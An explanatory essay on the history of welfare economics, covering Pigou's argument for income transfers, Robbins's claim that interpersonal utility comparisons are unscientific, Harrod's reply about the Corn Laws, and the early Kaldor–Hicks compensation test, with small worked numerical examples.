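# Robbins's rejection of interpersonal utility comparisons and the Kaldor–Hicks compensation tests

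## What did economists add up, and what did ordinal utility take away?

Welfare economics asks whether one state of affairs is better than another for the people who live in it. Most policies help some people and hurt others, so an economist who recommends one usually has to hold that the gains outweigh the losses. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that weighs one person's level of well-being, gain or loss against another's. English economists of the early twentieth century made such comparisons freely. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, argued that economics could not establish them scientifically. Nicholas Kaldor, John Hicks and Tibor Scitovsky then tried to judge policies without them, by asking whether the people who gain from a change could compensate those who lose. The same problem still arises whenever someone needs a single ranking from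 people who disagree, as when developers training AI language models fit one scoring model to the choices of many human raters.

The dispute is about utility, a number that represents either how well off a person is or how high an outcome ranks in that person's preferences. Much of the trouble began when economists moved from the first meaning to the second.

### Adding pleasures

Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, set out a procedure for adding up pleasures and pains in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For each person an act affects, the legislator values every pleasure and pain it produces by how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it comes, and counts the later pleasures and pains that follow from the first ones. The legislator then subtracts each person's pains from their pleasures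 and adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect legislators to work through all this before every decision, only to keep it in view.

The last step is to combine pleasures and pains across people, and Bentham's instructions for it amount to "add". Quinn (2013), in *Bentham on Mensuration*, argues that Bentham thought the legislator could know pleasure and pain only indirectly, and cites a manuscript on wealth and happiness in Bentham's own hand. In it, Bentham calls the individual's peculiar sensibility inscrutable and says that no general proposition is possible unless it is left out of account. He therefore treated people as alike, as a working assumption, because laws have to be general.

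In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth took it as an axiom that all pleasures can be measured in a common unit, including pleasures that different beings feel. He proposed as the unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, drawing on psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensation grows with stimulus. Each such increase was to count the same whoever felt it. In *Mathematical Psychics*, he also imagined a "hedonimeter" that would register the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The smallest noticeable increase is a common unit, but only because Edgeworth stipulated it. Someone who discriminates more finely between pleasures has more steps between misery and bliss, and nothing in psychophysics shows that this person's happiness should therefore weigh more in the total.

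Edgeworth then asked how to divide a fixed stock of goods so that total pleasure is greatest. He assumed that each further portion gives a person less pleasure than the one before, and he allowed people to differ in their capacity for happiness, meaning the pleasure they get from the same goods. Everyone starts at the point where life is neither happy nor unhappy, and the rest is handed out in small portions. The first portion goes to someone of the highest capacity, and the next goes to another person of the same capacity, who would now get more from it than the first recipient would. Eventually a further portion would give more pleasure to someone in the group below, so that group starts to receive portions too. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and people of greater capacity get more.

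Edgeworth believed that people's capacities for pleasure differed greatly and followed a pattern. According to Baccini's (2025) reconstruction in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, he held that a person's capacity for pleasure depended on their place in the evolutionary order. A rule that sums happiness therefore gave him an argument for inequality, except in famine. In that case he thought even unequals should get equal shares, because no refinement of pleasure at the top could offset extreme privation at the bottom.

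### Pigou's argument for transfers

Arthur Pigou, professor of political economy at Cambridge, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same materials. His argument is the one that Robbins went on to attack. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, reasoned as follows:

1. The more income a person has, the less intense are the wants that a further pound satisfies. This is diminishing marginal utility, "marginal" meaning "from one more unit".
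2. A rich person and a poor person are of similar temperament, so that the same income would give them about the same satisfaction.
3. A pound that moves from the rich person to the poor one therefore stops serving a weaker want and starts serving a stronger one.
4. Total satisfaction rises, as long as the transfer does not shrink the country's total real income, which Pigou called the national dividend.

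An invented example shows how the premises work together. A rich person has £900 a year, a poor person has £100, and each gets satisfaction equal to the square root of income, so the total is 30 + 10 = 40. Transferring £224 from the rich person to the poor one leaves them with £676 and £324 and raises the total to 26 + 18 = 44. If we drop the second premise and assume that the rich person gets three times as much satisfaction as the poor one from any given income, the total starts at 90 + 10 = 100, and the same transfer lowers it to 78 + 18 = 96. The division of £900 and £100 is now the best possible one, and the one that Edgeworth's handing-out of portions would reach. Diminishing marginal utility holds in both versions, so the difference between Pigou's egalitarian conclusion and Edgeworth's comes from the assumption about people's capacity for satisfaction.

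Pigou saw the weak point in the case for transfers and spent a section on it. He conceded that the case would be seriously doubtful if rich and poor were two races with different mental constitutions. He gave more attention to a milder objection, that upbringing equips the rich to enjoy a large income while the poor would waste a sudden windfall. He answered that people have time to develop the capacity to enjoy a higher income if the rise lasts or comes gradually, and that a new generation will grow up with that capacity, so differences that come from people's circumstances are no argument against changing those circumstances.

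He also argued that much of the satisfaction the rich take in their wealth comes from being richer than other people, and that they would keep that part if they all lost wealth together. He thought the figures left little room for doubt. By the estimates he used, the richest ninth of the British population received nearly half of the national income before the First World War. In four industrial towns, 16 per cent of the people in working-class households had too little income for an adequate subsistence, even if they spent it perfectly.

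The width of that gap supports Pigou's conclusion. In the square-root example, a small transfer from rich to poor raises the total unless the rich person has at least three times the poor person's capacity, and a modest difference in temperament would not be enough. His conclusion is therefore fairly robust, provided that an observer could find out whether one person has three times another's capacity.

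### Jevons's gulf between minds

William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of marginal utility theory, had already denied that an observer could compare the strength of different people's feelings. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, Jevons (1871) admitted that a unit of pleasure is hard even to conceive, but thought that one could estimate feelings from their effects on decisions, as recorded in prices, much as physicists measure gravity by the swing of a pendulum. But a person making a decision weighs only their own motives against each other, so the decision doesn't show how strong those motives are compared with someone else's. One mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but if it were more susceptible in the same ratio in every direction, all its choices would be the same and nobody could detect the difference. Jevons concluded that "every mind is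 thus inscrutable to every other mind."

Jevons did not think that economics lost anything by this, because economists can explain why people buy, sell and work if they know how each person weighs one thing against another. He assigned "extent", one of Bentham's seven circumstances, to the theory of morals. Extent is the number of people whom a pleasure or pain reaches. This was awkward because Jevons also accepted the utilitarian theory of morals, which judges right and wrong by the effect on the happiness of mankind. That theory requires the sum across people that he could see no means of making. He spoke of a "higher calculus" of right and wrong and left it for others to supply.

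### Preference order alone

Jevons thought of utility as an amount of feeling inside each person. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who taught at Lausanne, dropped the assumption that utility has an amount as well. He also disliked the word "utility" and wrote "ophelimity" instead. English-speaking economists took up ordinal utility in earnest after *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) restated his argument and rebuilt the theory of demand on it.

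An economist who knows how much utility someone gets from every possible basket of goods can work out which of any two baskets that person prefers. But someone who knows only the preferences can recover only the order of the baskets, and any numbers that rise with that order will describe it. Hicks and Allen give the example of five positions, each better than the last. One can label them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing the person does would be evidence for one labelling over the other.

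Utility of this sort is ordinal. Its numbers show only the order of preference, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. With cardinal utility, one can also compare differences within one person, and say for instance that moving from the first position to the second matters more to her than moving from the second to the third. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

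Marginal utility has to be dropped once utility is ordinal, because it is a difference between two utilities, and relabelling can stretch or shrink differences at will. Hicks and Allen replaced it with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a marginal unit of another. If someone would accept no fewer than two eggs for a small loaf, her rate is two eggs per loaf, and an economist can discover this by offering trades. In the older theory's terms, the rate is the ratio of the two marginal utilities, and relabelling leaves that ratio unchanged. If we replace a utility function U with any smooth increasing function f(U), each marginal utility is multiplied by the same factor, f′(U), which cancels in the ratio.

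The theory of demand needs only a consumer's ranking of bundles of goods. Facing fixed prices, she trades one good for another until the rate at which she is willing to substitute between them equals the ratio of their prices. Instead of diminishing marginal utility, Hicks and Allen assume that the more bread she has already traded for eggs, the more eggs it takes to compensate her for giving up another loaf.

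Pigou's argument fares much worse, because its first premise is a claim about marginal utility. Go back to the £900 and the £100, with both people alike, and square everyone's utilities. Each person still prefers more money to less, so the order is intact. The total is now 900 + 100 = 1,000 before the transfer and 676 + 324 = 1,000 after it. The whole benefit of redistribution has gone, and no choice that either person makes about their own income will show whether the square roots or the squares were the right numbers. (Choices between gambles carry further information, but Hicks and Allen were writing about choices between baskets of goods.)

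Edgeworth had defended measurable utility partly because theories of taxation depended on it. Hicks replied in a footnote that economists could build wider theories and fit the old teaching into them as a special case, "depending on the introduction of a particular ethical postulate". The interpersonal comparison would then return as an ethical assumption rather than a finding of economics.

### Ann, Ben and the two claims

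Ordinality alone does not explain why utilities cannot be added across people, as a small example shows. Ann and Ben have to live under one of two policies, P or Q. Ann's utilities for them are 3 and 1, and Ben's are 1 and 2, so Ann prefers P and Ben prefers Q. The table keeps Ann's numbers fixed and changes Ben's.

| Ben's utilities for P and Q | Sum for P | Sum for Q | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
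| 1 and 2 (original) | 4 | 3 | P |
| 1 and 8 (cubed) | 4 | 9 | Q |
| 3 and 6 (original, times 3) | 6 | 7 | Q |

Cubing Ben's utility numbers reverses the result without changing his preferences. If utility is ordinal, the original numbers represent those preferences no better than the cubes do, so the sum is meaningless. This much follows from Hicks and Allen's work.

If we could measure cardinal utility, we could no longer cube Ben's numbers, because cubing changes the relative sizes of the differences between them. We could still multiply them by 3, because that only changes the unit, like converting metres to feet. If there were a third policy, a gap twice the size of another would stay twice the size. But multiplying by 3 also reverses the result. Jevons made the same point with a larger multiplier when he described a mind a thousand times more susceptible than another.

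P gives Ann 2 more of her units than Q does, and gives Ben 1 fewer of his. P therefore has the higher sum whenever one of Ben's units counts for less than two of Ann's. The zero point of each person's scale does not matter, since adding 100 to both of Ben's numbers raises both sums equally. The ranking depends on the exchange rate between the two units, which cannot be found from information about Ann alone and Ben alone. Anyone who adds 3, 1, 1 and 2 without weighting them has already chosen a rate of one to one.

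"Utility is only ordinal" and "utilities cannot be compared between people" are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own argument. The first concerns what one person's numbers mean. The second concerns how two people's numbers relate, and it can be true even if each person's utility is perfectly cardinal. Nor does the first imply the second, since one can coherently judge that Ben is worse off than Ann while refusing to say by how much. (Which comparisons permit which rankings is a subject with a theory of its own.)

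Jevons reasoned about quantities of pleasure within one mind but denied that anyone could compare them between minds. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, conceded that satisfactions do not correspond to numbers in the way that lengths do, so it is meaningless to call one twice another. He still held that one can rank satisfactions and, in principle, the differences between them, which is close to a cardinal view in the terms used here. He also held that one can compare satisfactions between people, and he argued for this by analogy. Groups of people turn out to be much alike in the respects that objective tests can reach, so they are probably much alike in the others, and a given quantity of goods presumably yields similar satisfaction to representative citizens of Birmingham and of Leeds. He claimed this only for groups, not for particular individuals, but an argument about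 rich and poor requires no more than that.

Pigou accepted that choices could not settle the matter. A parent who picks a treat for one son over a treat for the other compares their satisfactions, but has no better access to them than an economist has. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, give such everyday judgements more weight. People weigh one another's interests whenever they give presents or bargain generously, without asking whether the comparison is scientific. Levy and Peart argue that economists who excluded such comparisons from their science also lost sight of the part comparisons play in the behaviour economists study, especially in sympathy and reciprocity. That is a good reason to restore comparisons to the description of how people behave, but it does not establish an exchange rate between Ann's satisfaction and Ben's, because two impartial friends of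 theirs might use different rates.

### Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Identifying one requires neither cardinal utility nor a comparison between people. You only need to know each person's own order of preference, so cubing or tripling Ben's utility numbers makes no difference. A third policy that Ann liked exactly as much as P and Ben liked exactly as much as Q would be a Pareto improvement on both. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. If P and Q are the only options, both are efficient, and neither ranks above the other by the Pareto standard.

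Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard than it sounds. If everyone wants more bread and one person owns all of it, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, because nobody else can get any without the owner losing some. Pareto was pleased to have shown that competitive markets reach an efficient outcome. According to the History of Economic Thought Website's *The Paretian System*, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that there are infinitely many efficient outcomes, and that the one competition reaches need not be the best for society.

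Pareto improvements are also rare among the policies governments consider. Pigou's transfer is not one, since the rich person loses £224. Reversing it is not one either, since the poor person would then lose. Pigou himself concluded in 1951 that without interpersonal comparisons, economists can still approve a change that gives somebody more and nobody less, but can say nothing about moving income between rich and poor.

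A single loser is enough to stop a policy from being a Pareto improvement, so the test becomes harder to pass as the population grows. If each person in a town of 1,000 independently had a 99 per cent chance of not losing from a reform, it would leave nobody worse off about once in 23,000 attempts. Compensating the losers can turn a change with both winners and losers into a Pareto improvement, but only if every loser is actually paid.

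Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, pressed the point in 1938 with the measure British economists were proudest of having supported, the repeal of the Corn Laws. Those laws had restricted grain imports. Repeal made bread cheaper but lowered the incomes of grain growers and their landlords. It was therefore not a Pareto improvement, and an economist who refused all comparisons between people had no grounds for recommending it. Harrod wrote that if such comparisons were strictly ruled out, "the economist as an advisor is completely stultified."

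## What exactly did Robbins reject, and does the argument hold?

Harrod was objecting to Robbins's short book *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). In the last chapter, Robbins discussed the argument that moving income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. He said the great majority of English economists accepted it as axiomatic, and he called it "merely specious". He revised the book in 1935 and replied to Harrod in 1938. Some of the changes in his wording over those years affect whether his argument works.

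### The argument step by step

Robbins starts from what the theory of exchange requires. A shopper compares a sixpenny loaf with the other things that sixpence would buy, and the baker compares the loaf with the money. An economist who knows both orders of preference can explain why the loaf changes hands without knowing whether the shopper gets more satisfaction from the bread than the baker gets from the sixpence.

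He then asks how two observers would settle a disagreement. If they disagree about whether a man, A, prefers one thing to another at given prices, they can ask him, or offer him the choice and watch what he does. But they might instead disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000. Asking the two men would not settle this, because each may claim to get more. A blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction, and neither man can look into the other's mind.

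Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. To show that a transfer from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, an economist has to compare the size of one person's satisfaction with the size of another's.
2. The theory of demand and exchange needs only each person's order of preference, so nothing in it supports such a comparison.
3. A statement belongs to science only if observation or introspection could verify it.
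4. Neither observation nor introspection could verify a comparison between two people's satisfactions.
5. People who compare anyway are relying on a convention about how to value satisfactions, and that makes the comparison normative.
6. Economists therefore have no scientific grounds for saying that the transfer raises total satisfaction.

Robbins supported the fifth step by pointing out how much the convention varies. Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. A visitor from another civilisation might tell us that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. According to Robbins, we could mock him or call his valuation hateful, but we could not refute him. Robbins also concluded that diminishing marginal utility does not show that a graduated income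 tax does less harm than a poll tax.

Robbins also made an independent argument in the same chapter. Even if economists could prove that a policy increases total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out, because that conclusion also requires the premise that people ought to increase total satisfaction. He used pork as an example. Economists can check whether its price moves with supply and demand by asking buyers or watching them. They cannot establish in this way that it is wrong to value pork, although that belief has greatly influenced how whole peoples behave.

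### Meaningless, untestable or a value judgement?

Robbins claimed that no observation can test interpersonal comparisons of utility and that such comparisons are value judgements. Later writers have also credited him with the claim that they are meaningless, which he did not make.

In both editions, Robbins wrote that the case for transfers makes assumptions which, "whether they are true or false", nobody can ever verify. Only a meaningful statement can be true or false, so his wording implies that he thought these assumptions had meaning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam nevertheless wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded the entire economics profession that interpersonal comparisons were meaningless. *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, published by Mises Wire, corrects this reading with long quotations from Robbins's 1938 reply.

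Other economists did take that view. Pareto wrote that a sum of different people's ophelimities "is an expression which has no meaning", in a passage that Drakopoulos (1989) quotes in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Murray Rothbard went further in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, arguing that "equal capacity for satisfaction" cannot serve even as an ethical assumption because equality requires a unit and satisfaction has none. But people can judge things equal without a unit, as when two children stand back to back and find that they are the same height. Bertrand Russell, whom Pigou quotes on this point, held that all measurement depends on immediate judgements of equality, which remain possible where measurement fails. Nobody can compare two minds this directly, but that is an objection to whether claims of equal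 satisfaction can be tested, not to whether they have meaning.

Robbins made the complaint about testing in both editions of the *Essay* and again in 1938, when he wrote that he could not believe it "helpful to speak as if" comparisons had scientific foundations. By scientific foundations he meant observation and introspection. He also called comparisons value judgements. In 1932 he wrote that a comparison "involves an element of conventional valuation", and inferred in the next sentence that it is "essentially normative". In the preface to the second edition, Robbins (1935) wrote that adding up or comparing different people's satisfactions involves "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact".

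In the same preface, Robbins told readers that, apart from a few supplementary remarks, he had left the section on comparisons unaltered, but he had rewritten several sentences. In 1932 he wrote that introspection does not enable A to "discover" what is going on in B's mind, and in 1935 he changed "discover" to "measure". He also replaced the claim that "in our hearts we do not believe that men are equally capable of satisfaction" with the claim that we do not regard their satisfactions from similar means as "equally valuable". But how much people feel is a separate question from how much their feelings should count. Someone could believe that the high-caste visitor gets ten times the satisfaction from his income and still deny that he has any greater claim to it.

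### Treating people as equals

Robbins was willing to treat people as equal, but he objected to the pretence that science had established their equality. In the 1938 passages that Mises Wire quotes, he describes his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and says that political calculations which fail to treat people as if they were equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". In a 1932 footnote, he wrote that it filled him with "unutterable fury" to be told as a matter of fact that he was as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour, though he toned this down to "indignation" in 1935. He was willing to accept equal capacity for satisfaction as a convenient assumption.

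Robbins thought economists could still comment on policy, just as botanists may have views on how to lay out a garden even though botany is not aesthetics. But he wanted them to make their welfare claims conditional. They should say that a transfer raises social welfare *if* people have equal capacity for satisfaction, and admit that this assumption comes from outside economics.

Robbins thought that separating questions of fact from questions of value would help people to agree where they could. In his example, a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation would probably never agree on whether it is right to charge interest. The same committee might agree unanimously on what happens when the state regulates the discount rate, or at least produce a majority report with Lenin dissenting.

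### Harrod and the Corn Laws

Harrod replied that economists who rejected Pigou's case for transfers from rich to poor could not consistently keep the case for free trade. He argued that one has to treat individuals as in some sense equal to show that the community gained more from the repeal of the Corn Laws than the landlords lost. The belief that twopence matters less to a millionaire than to a man on £25 a year rests on a similar assumption, though he warned against pressing it too far.

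To see where the assumption comes in, suppose that repeal saves each of 1,000 households £2 a year and costs one landlord £1,500. Economists can estimate those sums. The households gain £2,000 between them, so repeal does more good than harm unless each pound lost matters to the landlord at least a third more than each pound gained matters to a household. An economist who recommends repeal because it does more good than harm has to believe that the landlord's loss doesn't matter that much more, but can't confirm this from the price of corn.

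Harrod also thought Robbins was holding interpersonal comparisons to a standard that economists could not meet elsewhere. According to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Harrod regarded most of economists' achievements outside a limited field as full of conjecture, so he found it "possibly rather ridiculous" to be so strict about this conjecture in particular. He added that any given end can be reached in countless ways, so an economist who advises only on means still has to choose among them by some criterion of individual preference. Any ethical bias in advice about ends would therefore also appear in advice about means.

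Robbins answered in December 1938 in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment in the *Economic Journal*, and conceded the main point, that if comparisons are unscientific, economics as a science can prescribe nothing, not even free trade. He admitted that he had at first found this very hard to accept, but he had come to think his discomfort irrational, because he was only pointing out normative elements that had always been in the argument. He called the practical implications of the disagreement "very slender". He and Harrod both thought that economists should assume equality and work out what follows. Harrod counted the assumption as part of economic science, while Robbins thought its justification was "more ethical than scientific".

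Robbins held this view for the rest of his life. In 1939, Kaldor suggested that repeal of the Corn Laws was defensible if the gainers could compensate the landlords, and economists spent the next four decades trying to recommend policies without comparing different people's utility. According to Scarantino, Robbins judged in a lecture to the American Economic Association, published in 1981, that this programme had "broken down in the strictly scientific sense", because every policy recommendation involves judgements of value. He also repeated that nothing in scientific economics warranted interpersonal comparisons.

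The difference between the two men was as small as Robbins said on whether to tax imported corn, but larger on the adviser's standing. Edwin Cannan, Robbins's former teacher, complained in 1932 that people endow economics chairs and buy economics books because they think economists have useful advice to give. He asked why professors should destroy that demand by claiming not to know what "better off" means. Economists could see that Robbins left them free to hold opinions, but, as Scarantino argues, they wanted to give advice with the authority of science, and Robbins would not grant them that.

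### Does "untestable" imply "value judgement"?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "nobody can test this" to "this is a value judgement". Pigou supplies a counter-example. If someone destroyed all the thermometers and every similar gadget, people would lose their means of comparing temperatures, but some temperatures would still be higher than others. An opinion about which of two temperatures was higher would then be a guess about a fact, not a value judgement.

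Robbins bridges the gap with the word "conventional". Scarantino notes that he slides from "conventional" judgements in the *Essay* to "value" judgements in the 1935 preface, but he had already made the same slide in 1932, from "conventional valuation" to "essentially normative". Many conventions, such as the choice of the metre as a unit of length, are not value judgements, and the economist R. W. Souter objected in 1933 that every science rests on conventions, including pure mathematics. People in different places make different assumptions about one another's capacity for satisfaction, but this does not show that the assumptions are value judgements, since people have also disagreed about the shape of the earth. If, as Robbins wrote in 1932, we do not believe in our hearts that people are equally capable of satisfaction, then we have a belief about how their capacities compare, not just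 an attitude towards them.

By 1938 Robbins was close to a better version of the step. A government that sets tax rates cannot wait for evidence that may never come. If it aims to maximise total satisfaction, any schedule it picks will be right for some exchange rates between people's satisfactions and wrong for others. If the evidence favours no particular exchange rate, the decision to count everyone equally has to rest on something else, such as fairness. On this version, the comparison is a factual claim that nobody can check, and the value judgement is the decision to act as if everyone had the same capacity for satisfaction. This fits what Robbins told Harrod about the justification for assuming equal capacity. But the argument works only if the evidence favours no exchange rate, and that depends on whether any observation can count as evidence for or against a comparison.

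### Little, Pigou and other minds

Drakopoulos reports that the Oxford economist Ian Little, in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), held that interpersonal comparisons rest on observation or introspection and are therefore empirical judgements about the real world. An easier case than Robbins's two incomes shows why this is plausible. One patient on a hospital ward has a kidney stone and another has a mosquito bite. A visitor who insists that the patient with the bite is in worse pain is making a factual mistake, not expressing unusual values. A nurse would correct him by pointing to how the two patients behave, what each would put up with for relief, and how kidney stones usually affect people. Robbins chose a case with little evidence and concluded that there is never any evidence for such comparisons.

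Other economists came to similar conclusions. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that where people have similar preferences and expressive reactions, we may assume they get the same utility from similar situations. In 1979, Yew-Kwang Ng called interpersonal comparisons "subjective judgements of fact". He granted that nobody can make them with much precision, but denied that this makes them value judgements.

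Robbins has a good answer to the nurse. Her evidence counts only if the same groans accompany the same pain in different people. As far as she can observe, the patient with the bite might have the hypersensitive mind that Jevons imagined, which the patient's choices would not reveal and facial expressions might not either. She has to assume that people are alike, and the visitor denies that they are.

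This answer may rule out knowledge of other people's feelings altogether, not just comparisons between them. We directly observe only our own feelings, so if we may not infer similar feelings from similar behaviour, we have no good grounds for thinking that the man with the kidney stone feels anything at all. Pigou pressed this point in 1951. He wrote that nobody can prove that anybody else exists, yet everybody is quite sure of it. He saw no reason to reject every ordinary belief until someone proves it. He placed the burden of proof on the doubter, and argued that denying this would wreck "the whole apparatus of practical thought" along with welfare economics.

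Robbins is open to this charge because he accepts A's report of A's own preferences as scientific evidence. That report is evidence about A's mind only if A has one and uses words much as we do. He could have answered the charge by leaving minds out altogether and treating preferences as patterns of choice. A clause in the 1932 edition takes this approach, assuming no introspection and only that a buyer responds to given opportunities in a determinate way, but he cut it in 1935. This approach would have preserved the theory of demand, but economists could then have said nothing about satisfactions, comparable or otherwise. Alternatively, he could have granted that B has feelings and denied only that A can tell how strong they are. He moved towards this position when he changed "discover" to "measure".

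It is the most defensible form of his view, but it is hard to maintain. We rarely learn that another person is in pain without learning roughly how much. The signs that show us the man with the kidney stone is in pain also help us tell agony from irritation. If the likeness between people supports the inference that he is in pain, it also gives some support to the inference that the pain is severe, though not to a precise figure. So Robbins overstated his case when he wrote that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people", but his doubts about close comparisons still stand.

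How much those doubts matter depends on what a policy requires. In the earlier example of incomes of £900 and £100, a small transfer from rich to poor raises total satisfaction unless the rich person has at least three times the poor person's capacity for it. Anyone who thinks a threefold difference between rich and poor is unlikely, on average, can support the transfer without precise measurement. Ordinary evidence about human beings also counts against the claim of a ten-to-one ratio between castes. However, Pigou's argument from analogy is weaker than he allowed, because he drew it for random groups of people from the same country, and the rich and the poor are not random groups. People who get a great deal of satisfaction from money may be more likely to make it.

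Pigou himself gave up part of the theory that Robbins attacked. He said that because satisfactions have no zero point, it is meaningless to ask whether a tax proportional to income would impose an equal sacrifice on a person at every level of that person's income, a question he had asked in an earlier book on public finance. This problem arises in measuring one person's satisfactions and does not depend on whether two people's satisfactions can be compared.

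None of this affects the argument about "is" and "ought". If Little is right, economists might one day establish that repealing a duty makes people better off on balance. They would still need the premise that governments ought to pursue the largest balance of satisfaction. Souter suggested that economists could take that aim from ethics and investigate scientifically how to achieve it. Robbins could have accepted this, since it amounts to his own proposal that economists put an "if" in front of their conclusions.

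### Whom Robbins was attacking

The historian Roger Backhouse has questioned whether Robbins's real target was Pigou, as economists usually say, and his doubts have some merit. In the pages on transfers, Robbins names Edgeworth and Cannan as supporters of the argument but never mentions Pigou. His examples of economists who mix their subject with ethics are Ralph Hawtrey and J. A. Hobson, who wanted economists to judge the ends of policy as well as the means.

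Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay*, traces the same concern through Robbins's notebooks. As an undergraduate, he complained that students of politics constantly confused what is with what ought to be. In the winter of 1926–27, he asked in a note whether economics must include ethics, referring to Hawtrey's objection to Pigou, and answered "No decidedly not". His lectures of 1929–30 criticise Hawtrey and Hobson at some length. He also copied out Pigou's remarks on method and put *The Economics of Welfare* on the reading list. Robbins was trying to separate economics from ethics well before the *Essay* appeared, and his attack on comparisons looks like one application of that project. The attack applies to Pigou whether or not Robbins had him in mind, because Pigou's case for transfers needs the premise that rich and poor have similar temperaments.

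Scarantino asks whether economics and ethics can be kept apart as Robbins wanted. Scientists need values such as accuracy and simplicity to choose between theories, and moral values properly influence which problems economists study and what they do with the results. Robbins could accept both points, since he wanted to keep moral and political values out of the testing of hypotheses. But evidence seldom settles an economic hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and it may be reasonable for that decision to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Scarantino cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's work on a study of rats exposed to dioxin. Different groups of pathologists interpreted the same liver cancer data differently in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and Douglas connects the differences with their views on how strictly governments should regulate chemicals.

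The same reasoning applies to comparisons between rich and poor. Someone deciding whether the evidence for similar capacities is good enough might ask which mistake would be worse, overtaxing the rich or leaving the poor in need. Values would then affect whether people accept a comparison, even if the comparison is a matter of fact, which helps Robbins a little. But values would also affect whether economists accept that a minimum wage causes unemployment, which Robbins regarded as an elementary and perfectly neutral result. It is hard to see why only the comparison should be excluded from science. Scarantino himself thinks the dispute between Robbins and his critics is still open.

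### Why policy went on using comparisons

Most economists came to agree with Robbins that interpersonal comparisons were unscientific, yet governments kept adopting progressive taxes and national insurance, which Drakopoulos thinks presuppose such comparisons. He explains the mismatch by dividing economists after Robbins into three groups. Some gave up comparisons and tried to recommend policies without them. Others agreed that comparisons were value judgements but used them anyway, a position that Scitovsky took in 1951 and Robbins had anticipated. A third group, including Little, Harsanyi and Ng, regarded comparisons as factual. Drakopoulos concludes that positivism, by which he means admitting only verifiable statements, does not suit questions about collective welfare and that economists should give it up there.

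The history is weaker evidence for this than he suggests. Britain passed its National Insurance Act in 1911, before Robbins had studied any economics, and a parliament can favour the poor without economists' approval. People can also support such policies without comparing one person's utility with another's. Those who do not know whether they will fall ill can want compulsory health insurance for their own sake, and a voter can favour progressive taxes because she thinks them just. The inconsistency is real only for economists who defend a progressive tax on the ground that a pound means less to the rich and also teach, in the words of Henderson and Quandt's well-known 1971 textbook, that "interpersonal comparisons of utility are not possible".

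## How do the Kaldor and Hicks tests work, and why should unpaid compensation count?

Nicholas Kaldor, a Hungarian-born colleague of Robbins at the London School of Economics, answered Harrod in a short note in the *Economic Journal* of September 1939. He rejected Harrod and Robbins's assumption that any case for repealing the Corn Laws required weighing the landlords' loss against everyone else's gain. Economists need only show, he argued, that if every loser were fully compensated, "the rest of the community will still be better off than before" (quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law). Whether the landlords should get the money was a political question, on which an economist had no special authority.

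In the earlier example, repeal saves 1,000 households £2 each and costs one landlord £1,500. Each household could give the landlord £1.50 and keep 50p of its gain, which would repay him in full. Nobody has to know how much a pound matters to him or to them, because the calculation compares each person's position only with their own position before repeal. The test does not require the households to actually pay him.

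According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Kaldor attributed this test to the classical economists and presented it as more "objective" than the one Harrod had read into their case for free trade. According to the History of Economic Thought Website, Enrico Barone had hinted at the idea in 1908 and Jacob Viner in 1937. Kaldor's note is nevertheless usually treated as the start of what economists called the New Welfare Economics, largely because Hicks took it up within three months and built a programme on it.

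### Hicks and the thermometers

In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) admitted that, not long before, he would have agreed that welfare economics depends on the values of whoever writes it. He had come to find this "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept", and he feared that economists would use it as an excuse to avoid live issues. He still sided with Robbins against Pigou on interpersonal comparisons, but he thought economists had to judge how well an economy works, because people run it for a purpose. He likened the economist to an archaeologist comparing flint tools, who has to consider what they were for, unlike a geologist comparing rocks.

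The difficulty is that an economy serves as many separate sets of ends as it has members. Hicks compared the economist to someone who must take a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles and may give different readings. The economist could discard them and use his own, which Hicks called the way of the prophet and the social reformer, or he could combine the readings, as Marshall, Edgeworth and Pigou had tried to do. Combining them requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over another. Equal weights, he wrote, are "just one possible system of weights like the rest." He added that Marshall and Pigou had not followed their own principles, since they ignored the difference between a rich person's pound and a poor person's when they worked out their totals.

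Hicks followed Kaldor in looking for changes that make some people better off and no one worse off. He illustrated these with two regions that each produce the same two goods. Suppose the north must give up three bolts of cloth to grow one more ton of corn, while the south must give up only one. If the north grows a ton less and the south a ton more, the country has the same amount of corn and two extra bolts of cloth. An economist can find this waste without knowing anything about anyone's satisfaction.

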